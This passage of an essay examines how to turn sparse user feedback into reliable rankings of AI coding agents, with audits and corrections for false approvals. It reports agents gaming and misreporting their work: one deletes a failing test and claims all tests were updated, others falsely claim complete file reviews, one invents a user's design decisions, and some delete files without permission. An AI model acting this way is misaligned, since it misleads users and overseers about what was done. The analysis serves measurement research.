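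*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* builds on post-stratification, a less resource-intensive method that sorts interactions into groups, estimates quality within each group, and weights the estimates by each group's share of all interactions. This corrects for coders leaving feedback more often than people who want a recipe, but by itself it doesn't correct for coders leaving feedback more often when their code is broken.

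### Two signals that left out error-free work

Arena has twice revised a signal because it covered only the occasions when something had gone wrong. Until 30 September 2026, steerability measured how often an agent fixed a mistake immediately after the user corrected it. Suppose two agents each take 1,000 turns:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turns that the user corrects | 50 | 300 |
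| Corrections that work at once | 30 | 240 |
| Old steerability score | 60% | 80% |
| Turns that need no correction | 95% | 70% |

B gets the higher score, although its users had to correct it six times as often and were left with three times as many unsolved problems. Arena said it changed the score because an agent that made more mistakes had more chances to "pass", and one that got things right the first time earned nothing. The new version includes every turn that Arena can judge and gives repeated corrections more weight than a single correction that the agent resolves immediately.

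The old score would have been unreliable even as a measure of how well agents respond to corrections. Agent A makes few mistakes, so its mistakes probably come from the hardest requests, where they are also harder to fix. Random assignment gave both agents equally hard requests overall, but it didn't ensure that the requests each agent got wrong were equally hard.

Bash recovery had the same flaw. It counted how many more commands an agent needed after an error before one worked, so sessions without errors earned no credit. Any working command also counted as a recovery. For example, an agent that failed to install a program and then listed the files in a folder was counted as having recovered, even though the program was still missing.

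The rules for detecting errors were also crude. They sometimes flagged a test that had correctly found a bug or a search that had no matches, and they missed errors hidden in a chain of commands. On 12 October, Arena renamed the signal "bash reliability" and began using a language model to judge each command's purpose and result, and the cause of any error. The score is now the number of failures per command.

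(Parts of the help page, last updated on 18 November, still describe the older versions of both signals.)

The new bash score is better, but it depends on how many commands an agent runs. If one agent finishes a job in 10 commands and one command fails, its failure rate is 10%. If another agent uses 50 commands and four fail, its rate is 8%, so it scores better despite four times as many failures. An agent could improve its score by adding trivial commands that always work.

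Counting failures per session would avoid this, because random assignment gives every agent comparable sessions. In general, it is safest to use a denominator that the agent can't change. An agent could still score well by avoiding bash altogether, but it should lose approvals if that leaves work undone.

Using a language model as the judge also risks bias. In September 2026 Arena reported that such judges choose their own answers 70% more often than humans choose them. A judge related to a ranked model may also treat that model's errors more leniently. The risk is probably smaller here, because deciding whether a command failed depends less on taste than choosing between two answers does.

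In its announcements, Arena argues convincingly for both revisions, but it doesn't show that the new scores are more closely related to finished work than the old ones were. To test this, it would need an independent measure of success for some of the sessions.

### When the model changes partway through

A session normally uses one model throughout. But when Arena expects a reply to fail and break the session, it may use another model so that the user can continue, which complicates the ranking.

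Suppose model A breaks down in 100 of 1,000 sessions and succeeds in 60% of the other 900. The site switches to another model in each of those 100 sessions, and the replacements succeed in 60 of them. Model B never breaks down and succeeds in 57% of its sessions.

- If Arena credits the rescued sessions to A, its success rate is 600/1,000 = 60%.
- If Arena leaves them out, A's rate is 540/900 = 60%.
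- If Arena counts each switch as a failure of A, its rate is 540/1,000 = 54%.

A ranks above B under the first two rules and below it under the third. The third rule is right for someone who plans to use A without a backup. Crediting the sessions to the replacement models would mean scoring those models on an unusual set of sessions that had already gone wrong. Arena's help page explains why the switches happen but not how they affect the scores. A list of how often each model was replaced would let readers judge whether the choice of rule matters.

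### Several tasks, and users who adapt

Only the start of a session is randomized. The user's next request depends partly on how well the agent has done so far, so later tasks may differ between models.

Suppose two equally good models complete 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and half of the sessions consist of easy tasks. People with easy tasks are pleased with model A and stay for three tasks, while everyone else, including all of model B's users, leaves after one. A then completes 75% of its tasks and B 60%, only because a larger share of A's tasks are easy. Averaging within each session first gives 60% for both. The launch post describes one outcome per session, which would avoid the error if Arena averages this way. The error is limited in any case, because the launch week had only about 1.25 tasks per session, which means at most a quarter of sessions had more than one.

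Users also change how they work with the agent. In Arena's launch data, 50% of users took back some control after the first reply, and 22% handed over more. Someone with a weak agent may break the job into small steps, check each one and eventually approve the result. The approval then reflects the user's work as well as the agent's. Arena found that some models with low list prices were expensive to use, partly because users needed more turns to be satisfied. A ranking by final approvals should therefore be read alongside the number of turns or the time users spent.

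A disappointed user can also start a new chat, which is randomly assigned a new model. If the second model succeeds, the user may approve it and never rate the first. Because the assignment is random, no developer systematically benefits from receiving these second attempts. But a model whose disappointed users start again without clicking will look better than one whose disappointed users click "disapprove".

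The work agents do has changed since the launch. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) records that Agent Mode gained access to users' GitHub code repositories in August and to services such as Gmail and Google Drive in October. If these additions brought harder tasks, a model added in November has been tested only on the harder mix, while an older model's score still partly reflects easier tasks. Giving recent sessions more weight reduces this difference but doesn't remove it. Comparing two models only on dates when both were available would be fairer.

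### A baseline that moves

Each score is relative to the average model, so a model's score can change even if its behaviour doesn't. If 49 models have an average score of zero and a new model is added that scores 20 points above that average, the average rises by 0.4 and every existing score falls by 0.4. Adding five equally good versions of the new model would lower existing scores by 1.9, because each version has equal weight in the average. The baseline therefore depends partly on how many versions developers submit. Arena explains on its help page that scores move this way.

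A moving baseline doesn't change the order of the models or the gaps between them, so it doesn't affect a comparison of two models on the same day. It is a problem when the scores are read as a record of progress. Between the launch and Arena's ranking of 13 August 2026, the number of models grew from 18 to 49. GPT 5.5 (High) fell from +10.7% to +7.7%, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from +8.1% to +6.9%. The new baseline would have lowered both scores by the same amount, so it can't fully explain these drops. Noise or a different mix of tasks may account for the rest.

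The top score rose from +12.2% in August to +20.4% in a ranking Arena published in October. The leading models had improved by then, but Arena had also redefined steerability, so the rise reflects both better agents and a new measure. In November, Arena changed the scale from percentages to points. Arena could separate improvements in the agents from changes in the measure by keeping a few old models in service and scoring them by every new definition.

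### Equal weights on unequal signals

Equal weights are easy to understand, and they prevent anyone from tuning the formula to make a favoured model win. But they don't give each signal equal influence on the ranking. The signal on which models differ most has the greatest influence, whether or not those differences matter most. Suppose model A beats model B by 2 points on task completion, 1 on praise and 2 on steerability, but B beats A by 20 on bash reliability. B's average is then almost 4 points higher, although A did better on all three measures of what users thought.

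Rescaling the signals so that models vary equally on each would replace the problem with another, because a signal on which models barely differ would then count as much as one with large real differences.

The signals also overlap. Task completion, praise and steerability all depend on whether the user seems satisfied, so three quarters of the index's weight depends on users' impressions. Bash reliability doesn't, but it measures how the agent worked instead of what it produced, and agents ran bash in fewer than half of the sessions at launch. If a failed command spoils the result, the user may also withhold approval, and the index then counts the same failure twice. The user may not care about an error that the agent fixes within seconds.

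Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) is a real example of how much information an average can leave out. As of 22 November, it covered 1,064,228 sessions and 69 models. The fourth column below is calculated on the assumption that the index is a plain average of the four signal scores.

| Model | Index | Task completion | Average of the other three signals | Median cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
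| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1,487 | 1,338 | 1,537 | $33.11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | 1,380 | 1,334 | 1,395 | $8.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Max) | 1,329 | 1,346 | 1,323 | $8.38 |
| GPT-6 Astra (Max) | 1,279 | 1,298 | 1,273 | $13.43 |

Fable 5.2 leads the index by 107 points, but on task completion the three Claude models are within 12 points of each other and Sonnet 5.5 is first. Fable's lead comes entirely from the other signals. Fable costs four times as much as Sonnet, which a company might pay if it expects its programmers to work alongside the agent all day, since fewer corrections and complaints save them time. On these figures, a company has little reason to pay the difference if it mainly wants users to confirm that the job is done.

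## Checking reported success against verified results and later use

Arena's task-completion score counts the tasks that users approved. Someone has to check the work to find out how many of those were complete. Checking every task would cost far too much, but checking a few hundred per model is enough for a rough estimate of how often users approve failed work. Researchers can then use that estimate to correct the scores based on all the other clicks.

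### How to audit a sample of tasks

1. Draw tasks at random for each model from all its sessions, including those without a click. It's fine to draw some groups more heavily, such as one in ten disapproved tasks and one in fifty approved ones, as long as the analysis weights them back to their real shares.
2. Decide what counts as success before looking at the result. For a web page that tracks household spending, the criteria might be that it saves entries, adds them up correctly and updates the chart.
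3. Check the work itself, with tests for code, recalculation for spreadsheets, and experts for reports and designs. Don't tell the experts which model did the work or whether the user approved it.
4. Have a second expert judge part of the sample independently. If the two often disagree, the definition of success is probably too vague.
5. Ask the users again a few weeks later whether they used the result and what they had to repair. Where possible, look for traces of use as well, such as whether the code is still in place.
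6. For each model, calculate how often users approved good work and how often they approved failed work. Repeat the audit when the model, its tools or the mix of tasks changes.

The agent must not be able to change the tests that check its work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that had to update a set of software tests. It deleted one that kept failing and reported that it had updated them all. The remaining tests could all have passed without revealing the deletion.

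Experts should also reach a verdict before they read the agent's closing message, because that message may have misled the user. Even careful experts will sometimes disagree. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two researchers independently labelled 100 breakdowns between developers and coding agents. They agreed 92% of the time on whether the log showed the problem being resolved, but only 71% of the time on how much damage it had done. An audit should therefore ask experts narrow questions ("are the totals right?") rather than broad ones ("is this good work?").

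Following up with users catches faults that no test covered. A spreadsheet may pass every check and still be useless because the user's accountant needs the figures by quarter. But people who abandoned the result may be less likely to answer, so the company should report how many replied for each model.

### Correcting the reported rate

Suppose users approve 95% of the tasks that each of two models completes. Model A completes 70% of its tasks, and users approve 20% of its failures. Model B completes only 60%, but users approve 60% of its failures because they look finished.

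| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True success rate | 70% | 60% |
| Good work that users approve, as a share of all tasks | 66.5% | 57% |
| Failed work that users approve, as a share of all tasks | 6% | 24% |
| Reported success rate | 72.5% | 81% |

B leads by 8.5 points on users' reports although it is 10 points worse. An analyst who knows how often users approve good and failed work can reverse the calculation:

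$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{reported rate} - \text{false-approval rate}}{\text{approval rate for good work} - \text{false-approval rate}}$$

For A this gives (72.5 − 20)/(95 − 20) = 70%, and for B it gives (81 − 60)/(95 − 60) = 60%, so A correctly ranks above B. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The analyst needs to estimate the false-approval rate separately for each model. If the analyst audited only A and used its 20% for both models, B's corrected rate would be (81 − 20)/75 = 81%, and B would keep its false lead.

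The denominator measures how well users' clicks separate good work from bad. If users approved 95% of failures and 95% of good work, it would be zero, and the clicks would contain no information about success. The closer it is to zero, the more it magnifies errors in the reported rate. A 2-point error becomes 2.7 points for A and 5.7 for B, and would become 20 points if the false-approval rate were 85%.

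The error rates are themselves estimates, and with a small audit they are usually the main source of uncertainty. Writing $s$ for the true success rate, $r$ for the reported rate, $a$ for the approval rate for good work and $f$ for the false-approval rate, the standard error of the corrected figure is approximately

$$\text{SE}(\hat s) \approx \frac{\sqrt{\text{SE}(r)^2 + s^2\,\text{SE}(a)^2 + (1-s)^2\,\text{SE}(f)^2}}{a - f}$$

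Suppose the company audits 200 random tasks from each model and has so many clicks that the reported rates are practically exact. It could estimate the true success rate in three ways:

| Method | 95% margin for A | 95% margin for B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore the clicks and use the share of audited tasks that succeeded | ±6.4 points | ±6.8 points |
| Correct the reported rate with the formula | ±5.3 | ±14.0 |
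| Apply the audited success rates of approved and disapproved tasks to all tasks | ±4.1 | ±6.1 |

For B, the formula does worse than ignoring the clicks. The method in the last row is better for both models. In B's audit, about 70.4% of approved tasks and 15.8% of disapproved ones are good, so B's success rate is 0.81 × 70.4 + 0.19 × 15.8 = 60%. Tasks without a click can be added to the sum as a third group.

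The formula is more useful when the company wants to apply an old audit to new tasks. Suppose B's users start bringing harder jobs, and its true success rate falls to 40% while its reported rate falls only to 74%. The formula gives (74 − 60)/35 = 40%, the correct rate. The method in the last row gives 56% because it assumes that 70.4% of approved tasks are still good, when that share has also fallen. The formula assumes that users still approve 60% of failures, which may be wrong if failures on harder jobs are also harder to spot.

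Auditing a better model requires a larger sample, because fewer of its tasks fail. If a model succeeds in 90% of tasks, a random sample of 200 contains only about 20 failures. If users approved eight of those failures, the estimated false-approval rate is 40%, with a margin of error of about 21 percentage points.

### Agents that report work they haven't done

Users may approve a failure because the fault is hard to see or because the agent presented the work as finished. Suppose users approve 70% of the failures that an agent presents as finished and 5% of those it admits. If an agent presents 80% of its failures as finished, its false-approval rate is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 5% = 57%. If it presents half of them as finished, the rate is 37.5%. Differences in how honestly agents report can therefore distort a ranking even if users of every model are equally careful.

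Such differences are large in tests where researchers know the right answer. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked agents questions about an attached file after disabling the tools for reading it. The share of cases in which the agent failed to report the problem ranged from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi-k2. Those models are old now. The tasks were also impossible by design, so the test didn't show what agents do when they could finish the job.

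*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve newer models on long but feasible jobs. Each agent had to review a large collection of files, for example to audit the security of a billing service or check a set of mathematical proofs. Each collection fitted within the amount of text each model could handle at once.

The researchers measured what the agent had read by searching the session record for lines that appeared in only one file. They counted a file as covered if at least one such line had reached the agent. A language model then compared the agent's final report with the list of files the agent had never opened.

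By this lenient standard, agents left out at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of the incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. The researchers call both kinds of report misleading. The last column below adds the runs with complete reviews to those with misleading reports, giving the share of runs that would seem complete to someone who trusted the final report.

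| Model | Reviews that covered every file | Incomplete reviews with a misleading report | Reviews that would seem complete |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 75% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 95% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 96% | 97% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 90% | 92% |

Opus 5's reviews covered every file more than twice as often as GPT-5.6-terra's, but a user who trusted the models' reports would rate Opus 5 17 points lower, because it admitted more of its gaps. This is the same reversal as in the example of models A and B, but here the rates of misreporting are measured. However, the experiment had no real users, and some real users would have noticed that a review was incomplete.

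Agents that falsely claimed to have reviewed everything missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that really had. Agents that reported a gap in their review missed even more (77%), but their users would at least know the review was unfinished.

These rates are probably much higher than in everyday work. The researchers chose large collections with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the jobs mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between companies. Developers have since released newer models. There is strong evidence that misreporting can differ greatly between models, but the table shouldn't be used as a current ranking.

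A second experiment shows why an audit can go out of date. Smyth and colleagues told six of the models either to divide the reading among helper agents or to do it all themselves, with 600 runs under each instruction. With helpers, the share of complete reviews rose from 43% to 67.5%. But among the reviews still incomplete, the share with a misleading report rose from 81% to 94%. A user who trusted the reports would have seen the success rate rise from 89% to 98%, or 9 points, when it actually rose by over 24. A company that added helpers but kept using its old false-approval rate would correct the new scores wrongly.

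### How often agents misreport in real sessions

Arena has begun to examine agents' conduct as well as users' satisfaction. In October 2026 it published an Alignment Index comparing 27 models across 90,000 real agent sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 scored among the highest, and scores were improving from one generation to the next, but leading models still sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't. The index covers several kinds of misconduct, so a model's score can't be used as a measure of its false-approval rate. For example, a model that reports its progress accurately could still score poorly because it deletes files without permission.

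Zhang, at the research lab Transluce, separately measured misreporting in about 8,600 coding sessions, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and some from Transluce's own work. Zhang counts an agent as overselling if its messages would give a reasonable user a materially better picture of the work than the evidence available to the agent supports. A case is severe if the misreporting is blatant or has serious consequences, such as untested code going live.

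Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's. In one severe case, an agent had to interview the user about design decisions, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent invented a choice for each question and saved them in a document as the user's decisions. The user was baffled and objected, but a less attentive user might have approved the document because it looked complete.

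Claude Opus 5 judged the sessions using written rules. The researchers revised these rules after trying them on 100 random sessions, reading the cases marked severe and comparing the results with a small hand-labelled set. They also had GPT-5.6 Sol argue against every severe verdict and decide whether to overturn it. This removes false alarms but can't recover severe cases that the judge missed, so the 1.8% is more likely to be too low than too high. It also excludes milder overselling, which could still earn undeserved approval.

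Zhang warns against comparing models on these figures because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. Comparing the 1.8% and 0.1% rates has the same problem, since the two groups of users differed in their projects and habits as well as their models. A company shouldn't assume that either rate applies to its own users.

Tang and colleagues used a broader definition of misreporting and found it more often. They analysed 20,574 real coding sessions, including those in SWE-chat, and extracted 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to what an agent had done. In 22.6% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by announcing success too early. That is about 3,600 episodes, so at most 18% of sessions contained one. Problems became less common during the period studied, but misreporting made up a growing share of them.

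Their validation is more thorough. A language model first proposed 29,896 episodes, and a second pass rejected nearly half of them because the log didn't support them. Two experts then reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine. The language model's labels for the type of problem matched the experts' agreed labels 84% of the time. With errors that frequent, the 22.6% figure is a reasonable rough estimate, but it is too imprecise for comparing agents that are a few points apart.

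Neither study measures false approvals. Tang and colleagues counted only problems that developers noticed and objected to in the chat, which excludes failures that users approve. Zhang judged the transcripts whether or not the user objected, but didn't set out to compare the verdicts with users' ratings. The formula requires both the user's click and a verified result for the same task. Arena already has the clicks and session records, so it could supply the missing figures by verifying a random sample of tasks for each model.

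### Developers' estimates of the time they save

Even when the work is sound, users can misjudge how much the AI helped. The best-known evidence is a randomized trial by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI.

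| | Change in completion time with AI |
| --- | --- |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured effect | +19% |

After months of using AI in the trial, the developers still believed it had saved them time, although it had slowed them down. A survey of their time savings would therefore have shown a saving instead of a slowdown.

The slowdown finding is out of date. In February 2026, METR reported that in a follow-up with newer tools, tasks took about 18% less time with AI among developers who had taken part before and about 4% less among new recruits. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR considered the figures unreliable and thought the real speed-up was probably larger, because some developers wouldn't take part if they had to work without AI, and others held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR randomized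 the tasks it received, but those for which AI was most useful tended to be missing.

The 2025 trial is still good evidence that experienced people can badly misjudge how much time they save, but it is weak evidence of how wrong they are today, because the measured effect has moved towards what they believed. A company can check its own developers' accuracy by having them estimate the time saved on randomly assigned tasks and comparing their estimates with the recorded times.

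### From finished tasks to lasting value

A verified task is only a step towards what a company wants, such as a product that people use. Developers discard much of the code that agents write. Tang and colleagues cite an analysis by Baumann and others of 6,000 command-line coding sessions, in which only 44% of the agents' code survived into the final commits, the versions that developers save to a project's history. The rest wasn't necessarily wasted, because a discarded draft can help a developer find a better design. But a count of lines written, or of tasks approved along the way, would include all the discarded code.

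*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and others, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) per developer doubled, but the share that the company later reverted, or undid, didn't rise.

The constant revert rate is encouraging, because developers could have met the target with careless work. If 3% of changes were reverted before and after, a team that went from 100 changes to 200 would have gone from 97 lasting changes to 194. But the company had made output a target, so some developers may have split their work into smaller pull requests. Quality can also fall while the revert rate stays constant, if reviewers have less time for each change and miss more faults. For example, if the share of faulty changes rose from 6% to 10% while the share of faults found fell from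 50% to 30%, the company would revert 3% of changes in both periods.

A 2026 study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared coding activity with finished software. AI raised activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. If both figures applied to one team, 100 units of activity and 10 releases would become 280 units and 13 releases, more than doubling the activity per release.

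Part of that gap may be harmless, because each release may contain more improvements, and software for a small group of colleagues can be valuable with few downloads. But if people still need as long to decide what to build or to review the code, writing it faster won't speed up releases by the same amount. Either way, a company that used activity as a surrogate for releases would have overestimated the increase in releases about sixfold.

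These studies compare more AI use with less, so they don't show whether the model with the most approved tasks also leads to the most useful software. To find out, a company could randomly assign whole teams to different models for several months and compare their releases, faults and use by customers. It would need to assign whole teams because colleagues share code, so one developer may end up fixing faults that another introduced. Few companies have enough teams to detect a small difference between models this way, and a model may be obsolete before the results arrive. Companies will usually have to rely mainly on the audit of individual tasks, with an occasional long test to check that verified tasks still lead to software people use.

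### Where a user's report is enough

How far a company can trust users' reports depends mainly on what users can see when they make them. Someone who asks for a friendlier version of an email can read the whole result and is the best judge of it. But someone who asks for a security review can't tell whether it was thorough, because the review was meant to find problems they couldn't see.

Checking only the result also misses some failures. Singapore's AI safety institute and its Korean counterpart tested three agents (Singapore AISI, 2026). The agents often completed a task but mishandled data, such as by opening information they didn't need or disclosing it to the wrong people. A user who saw only the finished task would have had good reason to approve it.

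The harm a mistake could do matters too. A user may judge a holiday plan and a drug dose with equal confidence, but a company can tolerate far more false approvals of holiday plans than of drug doses. The placements below are judgements based on these considerations, because measuring the false-approval rate for each kind of task would require audits like the one described above.

| Task | What the user can judge at once | Use of the user's report |
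| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewriting an email, drafting a toast, making a picture to taste | The whole result | Sufficient |
| Changing the layout or colours of a web page | Nearly everything that matters | Sufficient, if the company also counts the corrections needed |
| Writing a program | Whether it runs on the cases the user tries | Needs an audit, with tests the agent can't edit and a later check for faults |
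| Building a budget or financial model | Its appearance and a few familiar totals | Needs an audit that recalculates a sample |
| Summarizing research or a large set of documents | Clarity, but not accuracy or what the agent skipped | Needs an audit against the sources and the session record |
| Reviewing security, contracts or proofs | Very little, since the user is relying on the agent to find the faults | Don't use; plant known faults and count how many the agent finds |
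| Handling personal data, payments or access rights | The visible result, but not leaks or unauthorized actions | Don't use; inspect every action in a random sample of sessions |
| Giving medical, legal or major personal advice | Tone and plausibility | Don't use; have experts assess the advice and compare later outcomes with a control group |
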